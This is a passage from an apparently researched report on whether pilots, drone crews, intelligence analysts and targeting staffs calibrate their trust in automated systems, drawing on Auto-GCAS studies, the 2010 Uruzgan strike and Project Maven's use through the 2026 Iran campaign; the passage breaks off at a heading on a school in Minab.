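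Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots before the Air Force fielded the system. They used questionnaires and interviews, and observed the pilots at length, including during flight tests, conferences and meals. Lyons and colleagues, reporting on the same research, found that the absence of false alarms did most to build the pilots' trust. The system's reliability in tests and its use of a manoeuvre that pilots already flew also helped.

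Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, relative to its capability. They tended to start with too little trust and end just below the ideal line, which Koltai and colleagues describe as calibration. However, the pilots recalled their earlier trust and judged the system's capability themselves, so the graph shows that their trust moved closer to their own opinion of the system, which may not have been accurate. The researchers also acknowledge that the pilots may have been too positive because they had helped develop the system.

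Researchers then studied ordinary F-16 pilots. The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year study with a large survey and planned visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in the first year's interviews that pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately, though they kept some scepticism. The pilots also reported that activations did not damage the system's reputation.

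Pilots also tended to attribute its faults to hardware. They may often be right, and the habit would explain why a fault damaged their trust less than one bad forecast damaged participants' trust in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. But a pilot who always blames a sensor could keep trusting defective software.

Saved lives probably did more than any briefing to make pilots accept Auto GCAS. *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* (Giardina, 2016) reports that the system had saved four pilots by September 2016, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its page *Auto GCAS*. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video in which an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground before the aircraft recovers. The video leaves a sceptic little room to argue about what would have happened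 without the system. Few automated systems produce such clear evidence that they were right. However, a list of saves leaves out unwanted activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

Pilots can also switch it off, so they give up less by accepting it. Researchers could record how often pilots switch it off and why, which would measure reliance better than interviews do.

The success of Auto-GCAS is nevertheless limited evidence about human oversight, because the system reverses the usual roles. The pilot flies while the machine is on the loop, monitoring the flight and stepping in if the pilot makes a fatal mistake. Pilots' willingness to be checked by a machine does not establish that they can check one effectively.

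Greater trust may also change how pilots fly. Three of the 15 test pilots said having the system would change how they flew, and one had felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. Some worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. Developmental test pilots typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the display could change how operational pilots fly.

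A modest change in pilots' habits would not cancel the benefit. The designers expected the system to prevent up to 98 percent of past accidents of this kind. If it prevented that many, pilots would have to get into such situations 50 times as often for the number of deaths to return to its earlier level. The danger is that new habits could lead pilots into situations the designers did not test, where the 98 percent estimate would be of little use.

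### Trusting an uncrewed wingman

Auto-GCAS has one task and one manoeuvre, but air forces are now developing uncrewed wingmen, also called collaborative combat aircraft, which would follow a pilot's general orders and handle much of the flying and fighting themselves. The technology is advancing quickly. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes AI taking full control of a Gripen fighter in air combat against a piloted one. Most evidence about pilots' trust in such aircraft comes from simulators.

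Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and two companies asked 13 experienced fighter pilots to supervise four simulated wingmen, watch them for errors and choose one to carry out a strike. One wingman was faulty in four of the six scenarios. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the faulty wingman increased the pilots' mental workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three. This is consistent with calibrated trust, but 13 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of trust, and these pilots knew that finding errors was part of their task.

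A larger experiment gave people more opportunity to follow bad advice. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator with four wingmen. In each of four missions, participants tried to distinguish real air defence targets from decoys. A tablet combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score against each wingman's own data, and they learned after each decision whether they were right.

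Trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 in the two missions with good or initially good advice, and 2.4 in the two with bad or initially bad advice. People also followed the system less when its advice was bad, but they did not fully make up for its errors. They identified targets less accurately in those missions, even though they had access to data they could have used to check the advice.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchored people's trust for the rest of a mission. Their evidence is thin, because an average over a whole mission includes ratings people gave before the advice changed. The paper's text and design table also give different orders for the good and bad advice in two missions. A real pilot would seldom learn so quickly whether he had attacked a decoy, so trust might follow accuracy much less closely in combat.

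The pilots in this experiment were more inclined to trust technology than the other participants, although they were older, with an average age of 50 compared with 33. Koltai and colleagues' test pilots had said that a younger "Nintendo" generation accepts automation more readily. Pilots who volunteer for a simulator company's study may well be unusually keen on technology, but age alone seems a poor guide to who will trust it.

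Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter instructor, thinks pilots will need to fly with real pilotless wingmen before they trust them. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, he says the wings on an aviator's uniform are "a sign of trust" because they show that the wearer has been through the same training and will behave predictably. He also wants to be able to ask a pilotless wingman afterwards why it did what it did. That would help with oversight as well as reassure pilots, provided the software's explanation reflects how it really made the decision.

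However, debriefs happen after the mission. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that as combat speeds up, people may come to see the human as a bottleneck. A pilot could understand a wingman's mistakes very well after the debrief but have had no time to stop any of them during the mission.

### Sound judgment or habit?

The controllers in Macdonald and Schneider's research wanted pilots with "skin in the game", but F-16 pilots accept Auto-GCAS, software that has nothing at stake. This may be because the software has much less discretion than a pilot. A controller cannot see how hard a distant crew is trying, so she may treat shared danger as a guarantee of effort. That guarantee is imperfect, since one controller said that frightened aircrew "won't come", and Askonas and Howard point out that a drone crew can ignore the danger to its aircraft. Pilots don't need to worry about effort with Auto-GCAS,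 because it makes the same narrow decision every time. An uncrewed wingman would offer neither shared risk nor a narrow task, so the pilot would have to depend on its record.

Professional identity affects how people read that record. Some test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when an engineer or manager did. Grindley, a researcher at the University of Southampton, surveyed 38 drone operators and found that those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drone systems as less trustworthy but did not distrust automation in general any more than the others. This could reflect loyalty to crewed flying, but these operators also know from experience what they miss by not being in the cockpit.

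One way to tell whether an objection comes from judgment or habit is to ask what would resolve it. F-16 pilots objected to false alarms, and when engineers designed a system that rarely gives them, the pilots accepted it. Their resistance was useful, because without it the designers might have settled for a system that pilots would switch off. By contrast, no improvement to the software could satisfy someone who believes that good pilots do not crash. Skilled pilots also black out and become disoriented, so acting on that belief can be fatal. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes of this kind in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system.

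The controllers' preference for a pilot overhead is harder to classify, because crewed aircraft and drones differed in sensors, weapons and training as well as in where the pilot sat. An exercise could isolate the effect of the pilot's location by having controllers work with the same crews over the same radio and video links, but telling half the controllers that the pilot was overhead and the other half that he was thousands of miles away. If the second group still trusted the crews less, better sensors would not raise that group's trust, but meeting the crews might.

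## How do drone crews decide what to believe on their screens?

Drone crews, whom ground controllers know mostly as voices on the radio, also have to decide what to trust. The pilot of a Predator or Reaper flies the aircraft and commands the crew, a sensor operator aims the cameras and targeting laser, and a mission intelligence coordinator exchanges messages with people outside the control station. Between about 2009 and 2015, when researchers studied these crews most closely, software could fly much of the route, but people had to work out what the video showed, so crews had to rely mostly on each other's descriptions of it.

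### How Reaper crews "build a picture"

Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot, studied how Reaper crews know what they know in his 2011 MIT thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*. He interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts in 2009 and 2010, and watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The geographer Derek Gregory gives these figures in *Predatory networks*, an essay for Geographical Imaginations, and notes that the published thesis is heavily redacted.

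Cullen calls the early Predator crew "a passive source of data". Over the Balkans in the 1990s, the pilot mainly programmed the autopilot to fly from one listed target to the next, then monitored the flight path. A planning cell in a tent next to the control station handled almost all communication with the outside world.

Crews and their commanders gradually changed the job by setting up voice links and chat rooms with analysts and troops. They needed these because the video was often hard to interpret. Cullen found that even on scripted training missions, Reaper crews routinely looked at something on the screen and asked, "What is that?" They called their work "building a picture", which meant combining the video with whatever commanders, analysts and soldiers could tell them.

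Crews also had good reasons to be wary of their equipment. *24/7* (Elish, 2018), a dissertation on the work behind drone operations, recounts Cullen's finding that early Predators often crashed because operators could not see any sign that the aircraft was becoming unstable. The manufacturer gave the first crews no manuals, so they developed their own workarounds and taught them to newcomers. *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Mica Endsley, the Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, later said the control stations "were designed by engineers for engineers" and gave this as one reason drones had six times the accident rate of crewed aircraft.

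Drone equipment can mislead a pilot even when it works correctly, so the pilot has to remember what it was last told to do. ASASI's *HF of RPAS* (2021), a presentation on incidents that remote pilots reported (not necessarily military ones), quotes a pilot who used the drone's movable camera to check that the aircraft was clearing its turns. When the sensor operator moved the camera, the aircraft seemed to be turning when it was not, and the pilot had to concentrate to avoid responding. The presentation also warns that a drone that loses its link to the pilot may carry out an old plan if the pilot has not updated its instructions for that situation.

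Cullen says drone crews redesigned their work partly to move from "low status" data gathering to interpreting information and helping commanders decide. Once the drones carried missiles, sensor operators in one Reaper squadron said they flew a "targeting pod", as fighter crews do, instead of operating a "sensor ball". According to Cullen, the squadron adopted fighter pilots' language partly to make crews more assertive.

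Assertiveness could help or harm oversight. A crew that sees itself as a passive source of data may pass on a mistake without questioning it, while a crew that wants a part in the attack may question only the information that could prevent it. Cullen watched training and did not count errors in combat, so his work cannot show which happens more often. He also set out to disprove the idea that drone operators are detached observers of automated machines, and Elish suggests that his commitment to winning respect for the crews may limit his analysis.

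### Who feels that they are deciding?

Elish did fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 at six locations in the United States. She interviewed Air Force officers, enlisted personnel and defence contractors, visited bases and attended industry conferences. She could not watch training or read the manuals, and she never saw an operation. Her interviews are therefore good evidence of how people in this field describe their work, but she relies on Cullen and official documents for what happens at the console.

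Elish's main argument is that a drone is more a large organisation than an aircraft. She cites an estimate that keeping a Predator or Reaper operation going for 24 hours takes 210 people, 61 near the area of operations and 149 in the United States. Different people fly the aircraft, interpret the video, give legal advice and authorise an attack. She argues that they have to create their "common operating picture" from one another's interpretations, although officers use the term as if everyone were looking at the same thing.

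This division of labour can leave nobody feeling responsible for the whole decision. Elish and Gregory both examine the records of a 2010 airstrike in Afghanistan. The ground commander authorised the attack on vehicles he could not see, after hours of reports from a Predator crew that was watching them. A colonel told investigators how hard it was for such a commander to see what was happening "with everything being painted for you". The Predator pilot wondered how the possible presence of children affected the rules for attacking, but weighing that was the commander's job, and the pilot said he was "not worried from our standpoint so much".

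Routine may further weaken the sense of deciding. A squadron commander told Elish that his pilots called their work "making the donuts", after a television commercial about a baker who gets up every morning to do the same job. Elish treats the joke as a sign of unease about whether drone work counts as proper military service. She did not test whether bored crews check less carefully, though Hawley's doubts about long watches over air defence systems give some reason to expect that they do.

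### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

The strike took place on 21 February 2010 in Uruzgan province. In *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, Holder re-reads the transcript of the Predator crew's conversation and says that no other American armed drone operation is publicly known in such detail.

American special forces and Afghan troops had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. The troops intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters to gather. The crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles heading towards the village, and the Predator crew, based in Nevada, began to watch them too. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. Holder says they were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety.

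Video screeners in Florida watched the same pictures as the crew and typed their observations into a chat room. The crew's intelligence coordinator read these out to the pilot. The pilot radioed a controller with the troops at Khod, and the controller told the ground commander. A screener's observation therefore had to pass through four handovers to reach the person who would decide.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, another essay by Gregory, traces these messages through the investigation files. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. When the screeners reported two children, the pilot told the controller there were "two possible children". Three minutes later, the pilot saw what looked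 like a scuffle and reported the "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners what they thought. A non-commissioned officer later insisted that all the reports of children had been only "possible", but the messages he had read into the record did not include the word.

The children's reported ages then rose. At about 7:30 the controller asked whether they were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator estimated their age at about 12, again without consulting the screeners, and the pilot reported "early teens". The screeners agreed, then reduced their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Elish notes that at another point the crew spent several minutes debating whether the trucks were Jeeps or Toyotas, and later settled on Fords.

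The screeners were sometimes wrong too. They reported no women in the group, although there were some. According to Holder, they also backed up the crew's identification of three rifles, but the passengers turned out to have no weapons. The screeners' second opinion was of limited use because it came from the same blurry video as the crew's.

The screeners' most important doubt was about where the vehicles were going. Around 7 a.m., two fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The crew and the controller considered whether the vehicles were leaving or "flanking", which means circling round to attack from the side. The lead screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. Nobody passed the screener's assessment on to the controller.

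The pilot later argued that treating the vehicles as a threat was "the most conservative call" because it protected the troops on the ground. An officer on the investigating team had understood "conservative" to mean holding fire. Both meanings are reasonable, so telling crews to be cautious would not have made clear which mistake to try hardest to avoid.

By this stage, almost anything the travellers did made them look guilty to the crew. When no rifles were visible, the crew supposed that the men had hidden them. When the travellers stopped to pray, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Investigators asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he answered, "travelled north". This resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that the Navy blamed for the Vincennes shootdown, but the Predator crew had more than three hours, compared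 with about four minutes for the Vincennes crew. The extra time did little good because the Predator crew used so much of it to look for evidence of an attack.

### An objection that never reached the commander

Staff in the operations centre at Kandahar could also see the Predator's video. The captain in charge overnight had been in the post for three weeks, and the more senior officers were asleep. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told investigators. His replacement arrived at 7:35, noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod, and fetched a military lawyer.

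The lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, which others had neglected to ask. A sergeant measured the distance on a map as 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that he saw no hostile act or intent and not enough grounds for an airstrike. He recommended a show of force instead.

Meanwhile, a colonel at the next headquarters up, in Bagram, pressed for a strike, rejecting his deputy's argument for waiting until the troops could see the vehicles themselves. The colonel believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod, although an icon on the video feed, which he later admitted he had missed, showed their direction. The commander at Kandahar understood that his superior wanted an attack, but chose to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

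This shows people checking a proposed attack and resisting pressure from above, but it made no difference because the ground commander did not know about the discussion. He was receiving new reports of fighters gathering and of women and children leaving nearby villages, and he decided on his own authority to attack. He said he told Kandahar beforehand, but the duty officer there insisted that he would have stopped the strike if he had known. The available record of the ground commander's reports ends at 6:50, so investigators could not confirm his account.

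| Doubt | Who raised it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| There are children with the vehicles | Screeners in Florida | The crew passed it on as "possible children", then "early teens" |
| The vehicles are leaving | Screeners in Florida | The crew did not pass it on |
| It would be better to wait until the troops can see them | Deputy at Bagram | The colonel rejected it |
| There are insufficient grounds for a strike | Lawyer at Kandahar | His commander chose a search instead, but the ground commander did not hear of it |

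People also disagreed widely about how soon the vehicles could reach Khod. The ground commander thought 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at Kandahar 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots about three hours. Anyone who knew the distance could have quickly checked the ground commander's estimate without better video. To cover 12.8 kilometres in 15 to 20 minutes, the vehicles would have needed to average 38 to 51 kilometres an hour, even in a straight line. Gregory says they rarely exceeded 16 on the rough ground, although they had recently sped up.

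At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. Their crews could not see the Predator's video and believed they were helping troops already under attack. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached the helicopter crews as an emergency. Within six minutes of the strike, someone reported women near the wreckage, and reports of children followed. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the deaths at up to 23, while Holder says the military's investigations concluded that as many as 16 people died.

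The helicopter crews trusted the controller, and he mostly trusted the Predator crew, but the Predator crew trusted the screeners selectively. They welcomed reports of weapons but disputed reports of children. In terms of signal detection theory, they needed less evidence to believe in a threat than to doubt one.

Even a moderate preference of this kind compounds over several handovers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each person passes on 90 percent of the reports that suggest a threat and 50 percent of those that cast doubt on it. After four handovers, about 66 percent of the reports suggesting a threat would reach the commander, but only about 6 percent of those casting doubt. The commander could weigh everything he heard fairly and still get a badly distorted picture.

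### How much was the Predator crew's fault?

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the main investigation, named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision, and poorly defined terms. He was especially harsh about the crew, calling them "almost juvenile in their desire to engage the targets". Much in the transcript supports that description. Elish quotes the pilot saying early on that he hoped they would "get to shoot the truck with all the dudes in it".

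A second investigation, by Brigadier General Robert Otto, focused on the crew. According to Holder, Otto agreed about the basic facts but thought McHale had overstated the crew's importance. The US Air Force (2010) also stressed in a public statement that the problems involved both ground and air units. The events at Kandahar and Bagram suggest that this claim had merit, although the Air Force had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

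Holder is an ethnomethodologist, a sociologist who studies how people make sense of their work as they do it. He warns that the transcript makes the crew look more central than they were. It combines their intercom with their radio, so it records everything they said and heard. The controller appears only when he talks to them, and the officers at Kandahar and Bagram hardly appear at all. Anyone who reads only this document, available in the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), gets only the view from the crew's control station in Nevada. The crew could easily become what Elish elsewhere calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

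Holder's best example is a remark the sensor operator made to the intelligence coordinator a minute before the strike: "Remember, Killchain!" The crew's safety observer explained to investigators that people typed "kill chain" in the chat room to tell others to stop sending unnecessary messages. The sensor operator was teasing a younger colleague about remembering to do it. Without that explanation, the remark sounds like an eager reminder to get on with the killing, because in military writing the kill chain is the process of finding and destroying a target.

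This corrects one misreading but does not excuse the rest of the conversation. It also reveals another weakness, because the screeners reached the crew through the chat room. The signal was supposed to let relevant messages through, but a screener with a doubt would have to judge whether it was relevant enough to interrupt. The coordinator who received those doubts was also one of the younger airmen. sUAS News (2013) quotes an Air Force instructor who worried that enlisted trainees might think they shouldn't talk to officers, and who wanted them to speak up when a pilot made a mistake. In Uruzgan, though, the sensor operator spoke up constantly but mostly agreed with the pilot.

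Holder concludes that the crew were peripheral to the final decision, which seems right, since the decision apparently surprised them. But they strongly influenced what the commander knew. If they had passed on the screener's view that the vehicles were leaving, he might still have attacked, given the other reports he was receiving, but he would at least have had a reason to ask how far away the vehicles were.

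### What would image recognition change?

People, not software, misread poor camera images from Uruzgan as showing rifles, human shields and a flanking manoeuvre, so the case is weak evidence about automation bias. Like other accident inquiries, this one also cannot show how often crews catch such mistakes.

This case is better evidence of what might happen to a machine's output after it reaches the screen. Elish describes a 2009 Air Force plan in which drones would use AI to detect threats and targets, with people increasingly "on the loop". Suppose software had replaced the screeners and labelled one figure "child, 70 percent" and an object "rifle, 70 percent". A crew hoping to attack could have accepted the rifle label and disputed the child label, just as this crew did with human screeners. Somebody repeating a label over the radio could also have left out the 70 percent.

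The choice of labels matters too. The crew called the men "MAMs", for military-aged males. McHale recommended banning the term because it had come to imply hostility. Software that accurately identifies military-aged males might still encourage the same assumption, perhaps more strongly, because a label on a screen can look like a measurement.

But some automation would have helped without requiring software to judge who was an enemy. A display that showed the ground commander the vehicles' distance, direction and likely arrival time would have made it unnecessary for a lawyer to ask Cowan's question. A system that sent the screeners' assessments directly to the controller would have removed two of the four handovers.

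The fieldwork is much less informative about how far crews would trust image recognition software. Crews could ask a human screener to look again and knew roughly what the screener could see. They might defer more to software that had been right hundreds of times, or dismiss it after one obvious mistake, as many of the Australian cadets did.

Some Ukrainian drone pilots now use automated target lock. The pilot picks a target on the video, and the software keeps the drone aimed at it, even if jamming cuts the connection. A pilot who is still connected may notice if the lock slips onto the wrong vehicle, but the lock does nothing to correct a pilot who has chosen the wrong vehicle. Once the connection is gone, nobody can call off the attack. Cullen and Elish finished their fieldwork years before such drones became common, so their findings cannot show when Ukrainian pilots accept the lock and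 when they refuse to use it.

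## Do intelligence analysts and targeting staffs check what the machine proposes?

The screeners in Florida who watched the Uruzgan convoy were doing a form of intelligence analysis. Analysts learn to ask where a report came from, to separate fact from interpretation and to state how sure they are. Targeting staffs use much of the same information to draw up a list of things to attack, often against a deadline. Both groups now work with software that sorts the material before they see it. Researchers have mostly asked analysts what they want from the software, and armed forces have mostly publicised how much faster it makes their targeting. Nobody seems to have published how many of the software's mistakes either group catches.

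### What analysts want to know first

The most detailed interviews come from Britain, where the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, runs a security research centre called CETaS. The centre's 2022 paper, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, drew on consultations with people in the field. According to the trade publication UKAuthority, it concluded that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data, but that much depends on the analyst's expertise. Anyone who introduces such software also needs to understand the conditions in which analysts really work.

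*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a second CETaS study, examined what happens when analysts pass AI-based findings to senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. They excluded operational and tactical decisions, so the study is evidence about the intelligence profession's habits but not about how anyone picks targets.

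The interviews, together with the researchers' own advice, suggest what a careful analyst asks before relying on a system:

- How often is it wrong? This includes its precision (the share of its alerts that are right) and its recall (the share of real cases that it finds).
- Where did its training data come from, and who built it?
- Has it worked on problems like this one before?
- Could a simpler method, which people can follow, do the job?
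- If it is a language model, does it cite its sources accurately enough for someone to check them?
- Does anything other than AI support its answer?

A system's good track record can go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine learning models got worse over time in 91 percent of cases, as the data they were used on drifted from the data they were trained on.

Smaller studies have similar findings. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) collected incidents in which people doing intelligence work had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The most prominent factors were how well the system performed and whether people could understand its output. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), based on interviews with six defence intelligence analysts, describes a similar need to inspect a system and verify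 how it works. These studies cover what leads analysts to trust a system, which may not be a good reason to trust it, as with the clinicians misled by a readable explanation.

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a user's trust in a system depends on how other people interact with it, as well as on whether they recommend it. In a targeting cell, a newcomer who sees her colleagues approve nominations in a few seconds might conclude that the nominations are usually good, but her colleagues could have reached the same conclusion by watching each other.

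Checking also takes time, and Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating the software's output by hand could cancel out the time the software saves. Even an analyst who checks every result sees only what the software has selected, which the researchers compare to searching one haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field.

### How a caveat shrinks on its way up

Caveats went missing from British intelligence assessments long before AI. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements about Iraq's weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. Analysts now use a Probability Yardstick, which sets the words they may use to describe likelihood, and an Analytical Confidence Rating, which describes how sound the basis for a judgement is.

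Hughes and colleagues propose fitting AI into this scheme through what they call "dimensionality reduction":

1. The analyst starts with technical measures such as error rates, precision, recall and the origin of the training data.
2. She reduces these to two, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. She combines the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. That rating helps her choose the wording of the final assessment.

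A minister sees only the analyst's wording. Analysts already treat other sources this way, and a minister with ten minutes could do little with a table of recall rates. But the process can remove information the decision depends on. Two image-recognition models could each be wrong 10 percent of the time overall. The first has the same error rate in all weather, while the second is wrong 2 percent of the time under clear skies and 42 percent under cloud, and four-fifths of its pictures are clear. The consistency score might alert the analyst to the difference, but once she has combined that score with accuracy, the minister cannot tell that the second model is much less reliable under cloud.

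The exercise with senior officials was more encouraging. They considered an election security scenario with made-up findings from an imaginary but plausible AI system, and were more critical of these findings than officials usually are of other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why, and would have used its findings to start an investigation but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. One official said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel able to decide. People with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut the others out of parts of it.

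But these officials knew that AI had produced the findings. They could question an expert in the room, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that being watched by researchers may have changed the officials' behaviour. In ordinary work, the interviewees generally thought that analysts need only state in a final report that they had used AI. If its role was minor, they might not mention it. One reason to say little is that detail about a tool can lead readers to give it too much weight. Still, officials cannot apply their scepticism about AI to a report that does not mention it, so almost all the checking falls to the analyst.

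Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as they get used to AI, and suggest that expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Familiarity alone seems a poor reason to stop the briefings. A record of how often officials had questioned the AI's findings and been right would be a better basis for that decision.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

American targeting staffs have gone much further in using AI. Project Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team under Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, to bring AI into military operations. The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to work with the team, but Cukor was more interested in connecting intelligence to attacks. He found a willing partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco,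 2024) describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise.

Soldiers' first reactions to the AI were poor. One said bluntly that it did not work. Experience changed such opinions, but not simply from distrust to trust. Some soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse because the weather had changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop.

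This is some of the best evidence that a targeting staff checks its software and acts on what it finds. It helped that the developers sat beside the soldiers, a separate company tested the algorithms continuously, and new versions arrived about every 90 days, so a complaint could lead to a repair. In an exercise, the organisers also know where the practice targets are. A person looking at the picture has a good chance of seeing a failure caused by bad weather, but an out-of-date record of what a building is used for may look exactly like a correct one.

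The table sets out the steps from detection to strike in Probasco's account of the exercises.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Highlights images that may show targets | Analysts review the highlighted images |
| Identify and locate | Brings together data from many sensors | Soldiers establish what the object is and where it is |
| Filter and prioritise | Organises the candidates | Decision-makers choose among the lawful, valid targets |
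| Approve | Carries the request up the chain of command | Commanders approve the strike or refuse it |
| Assign and fire | Passes the target to a firing unit | The unit fires |
| Assess | Stores reports of the damage | Analysts examine the result |

Probasco withheld details of how the system works because the military still uses it. She does not give the rank of the person who approves each kind of strike or say how often anyone refuses one.

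A person is involved at every step, but these people do not necessarily check the target independently. Suppose three people in a row each use their own information and catch 60 percent of the wrong targets that reach them. About 6 percent of the wrong targets would get past all three. If the second and third only confirm that the first has signed, 40 percent would get past. The true figure for a real cell could be close to either, because everyone in it may be looking at the same screen.

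With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and Probasco says experts widely regard it as the most efficient in American military history. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven cut the time needed for targeting by a factor of 100, but the hundredfold difference in Probasco's study is in staff numbers.

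Many of the 2,000 probably spent their days copying, relaying and reformatting information, and removing that work is an improvement. Probasco describes the manual process as full of opportunities for error. In Uruzgan, doubts got lost in the handovers, but the lawyer at Kandahar, an extra person in the chain, asked the most useful question. We cannot tell from staff numbers how many of the missing 1,980 people used to ask such questions. "Performance" here means efficiency, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell.

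The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, also judged the project by how efficiently it produced targets, not by whether it met technical milestones. This gave developers useful freedom, but refusing a target slows the count, and the measure doesn't reward a soldier for refusing a bad one. The corps wanted firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. C4ISRNET reported that by August 2024 the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute. That sounds like the time it takes to hand a target on, and may include very little examination.

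Accuracy figures are scarcer and older. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate was less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times reports these figures, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The software has changed a good deal since then.

Even so, the figures help explain why a force would use software that is worse than its own analysts. Suppose they mean the share of real objects that each one finds, and that every image contains one object. A staff with time to examine 100 images by hand would find 84 objects. If the same staff could review the software's highlights from 1,000 images, 600 objects would be highlighted. If they confirmed 84 percent of these, they would find 504. That is six times as many targets, but they would miss about half of the objects in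 the images, instead of 16 percent. An army looking for tanks to attack can accept this. Missing signs that civilians are present is more serious, and an analyst who reviews only the highlights has no reason to look for signs the software missed.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Kurilla later led Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and brought parts of Maven with him. Under his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, the command used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. By then Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington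 Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them.

American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a think tank estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). Vision of Humanity reports that Central Command's total had passed 13,000 by 9 April. Cooper said in March that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or even days, according to DefenseScoop. He also said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when.

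Cooper's two statements are compatible, but they leave out how long a person looks at a target after the software has finished. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed in the war.

Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports the view of experts that human oversight is shrinking to a rubber stamp. The Decoder reports that the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as American forces struck, though the Washington Post's figure was "hundreds". The Decoder's totals would support the experts' view if the suggested targets were the ones struck, but nobody has published a list that would allow a comparison. The approval rate could be very high, but some of the targets struck may have come from plans that were years old, and people may have rejected some of the software's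 suggestions and added other targets.

### The school in Minab

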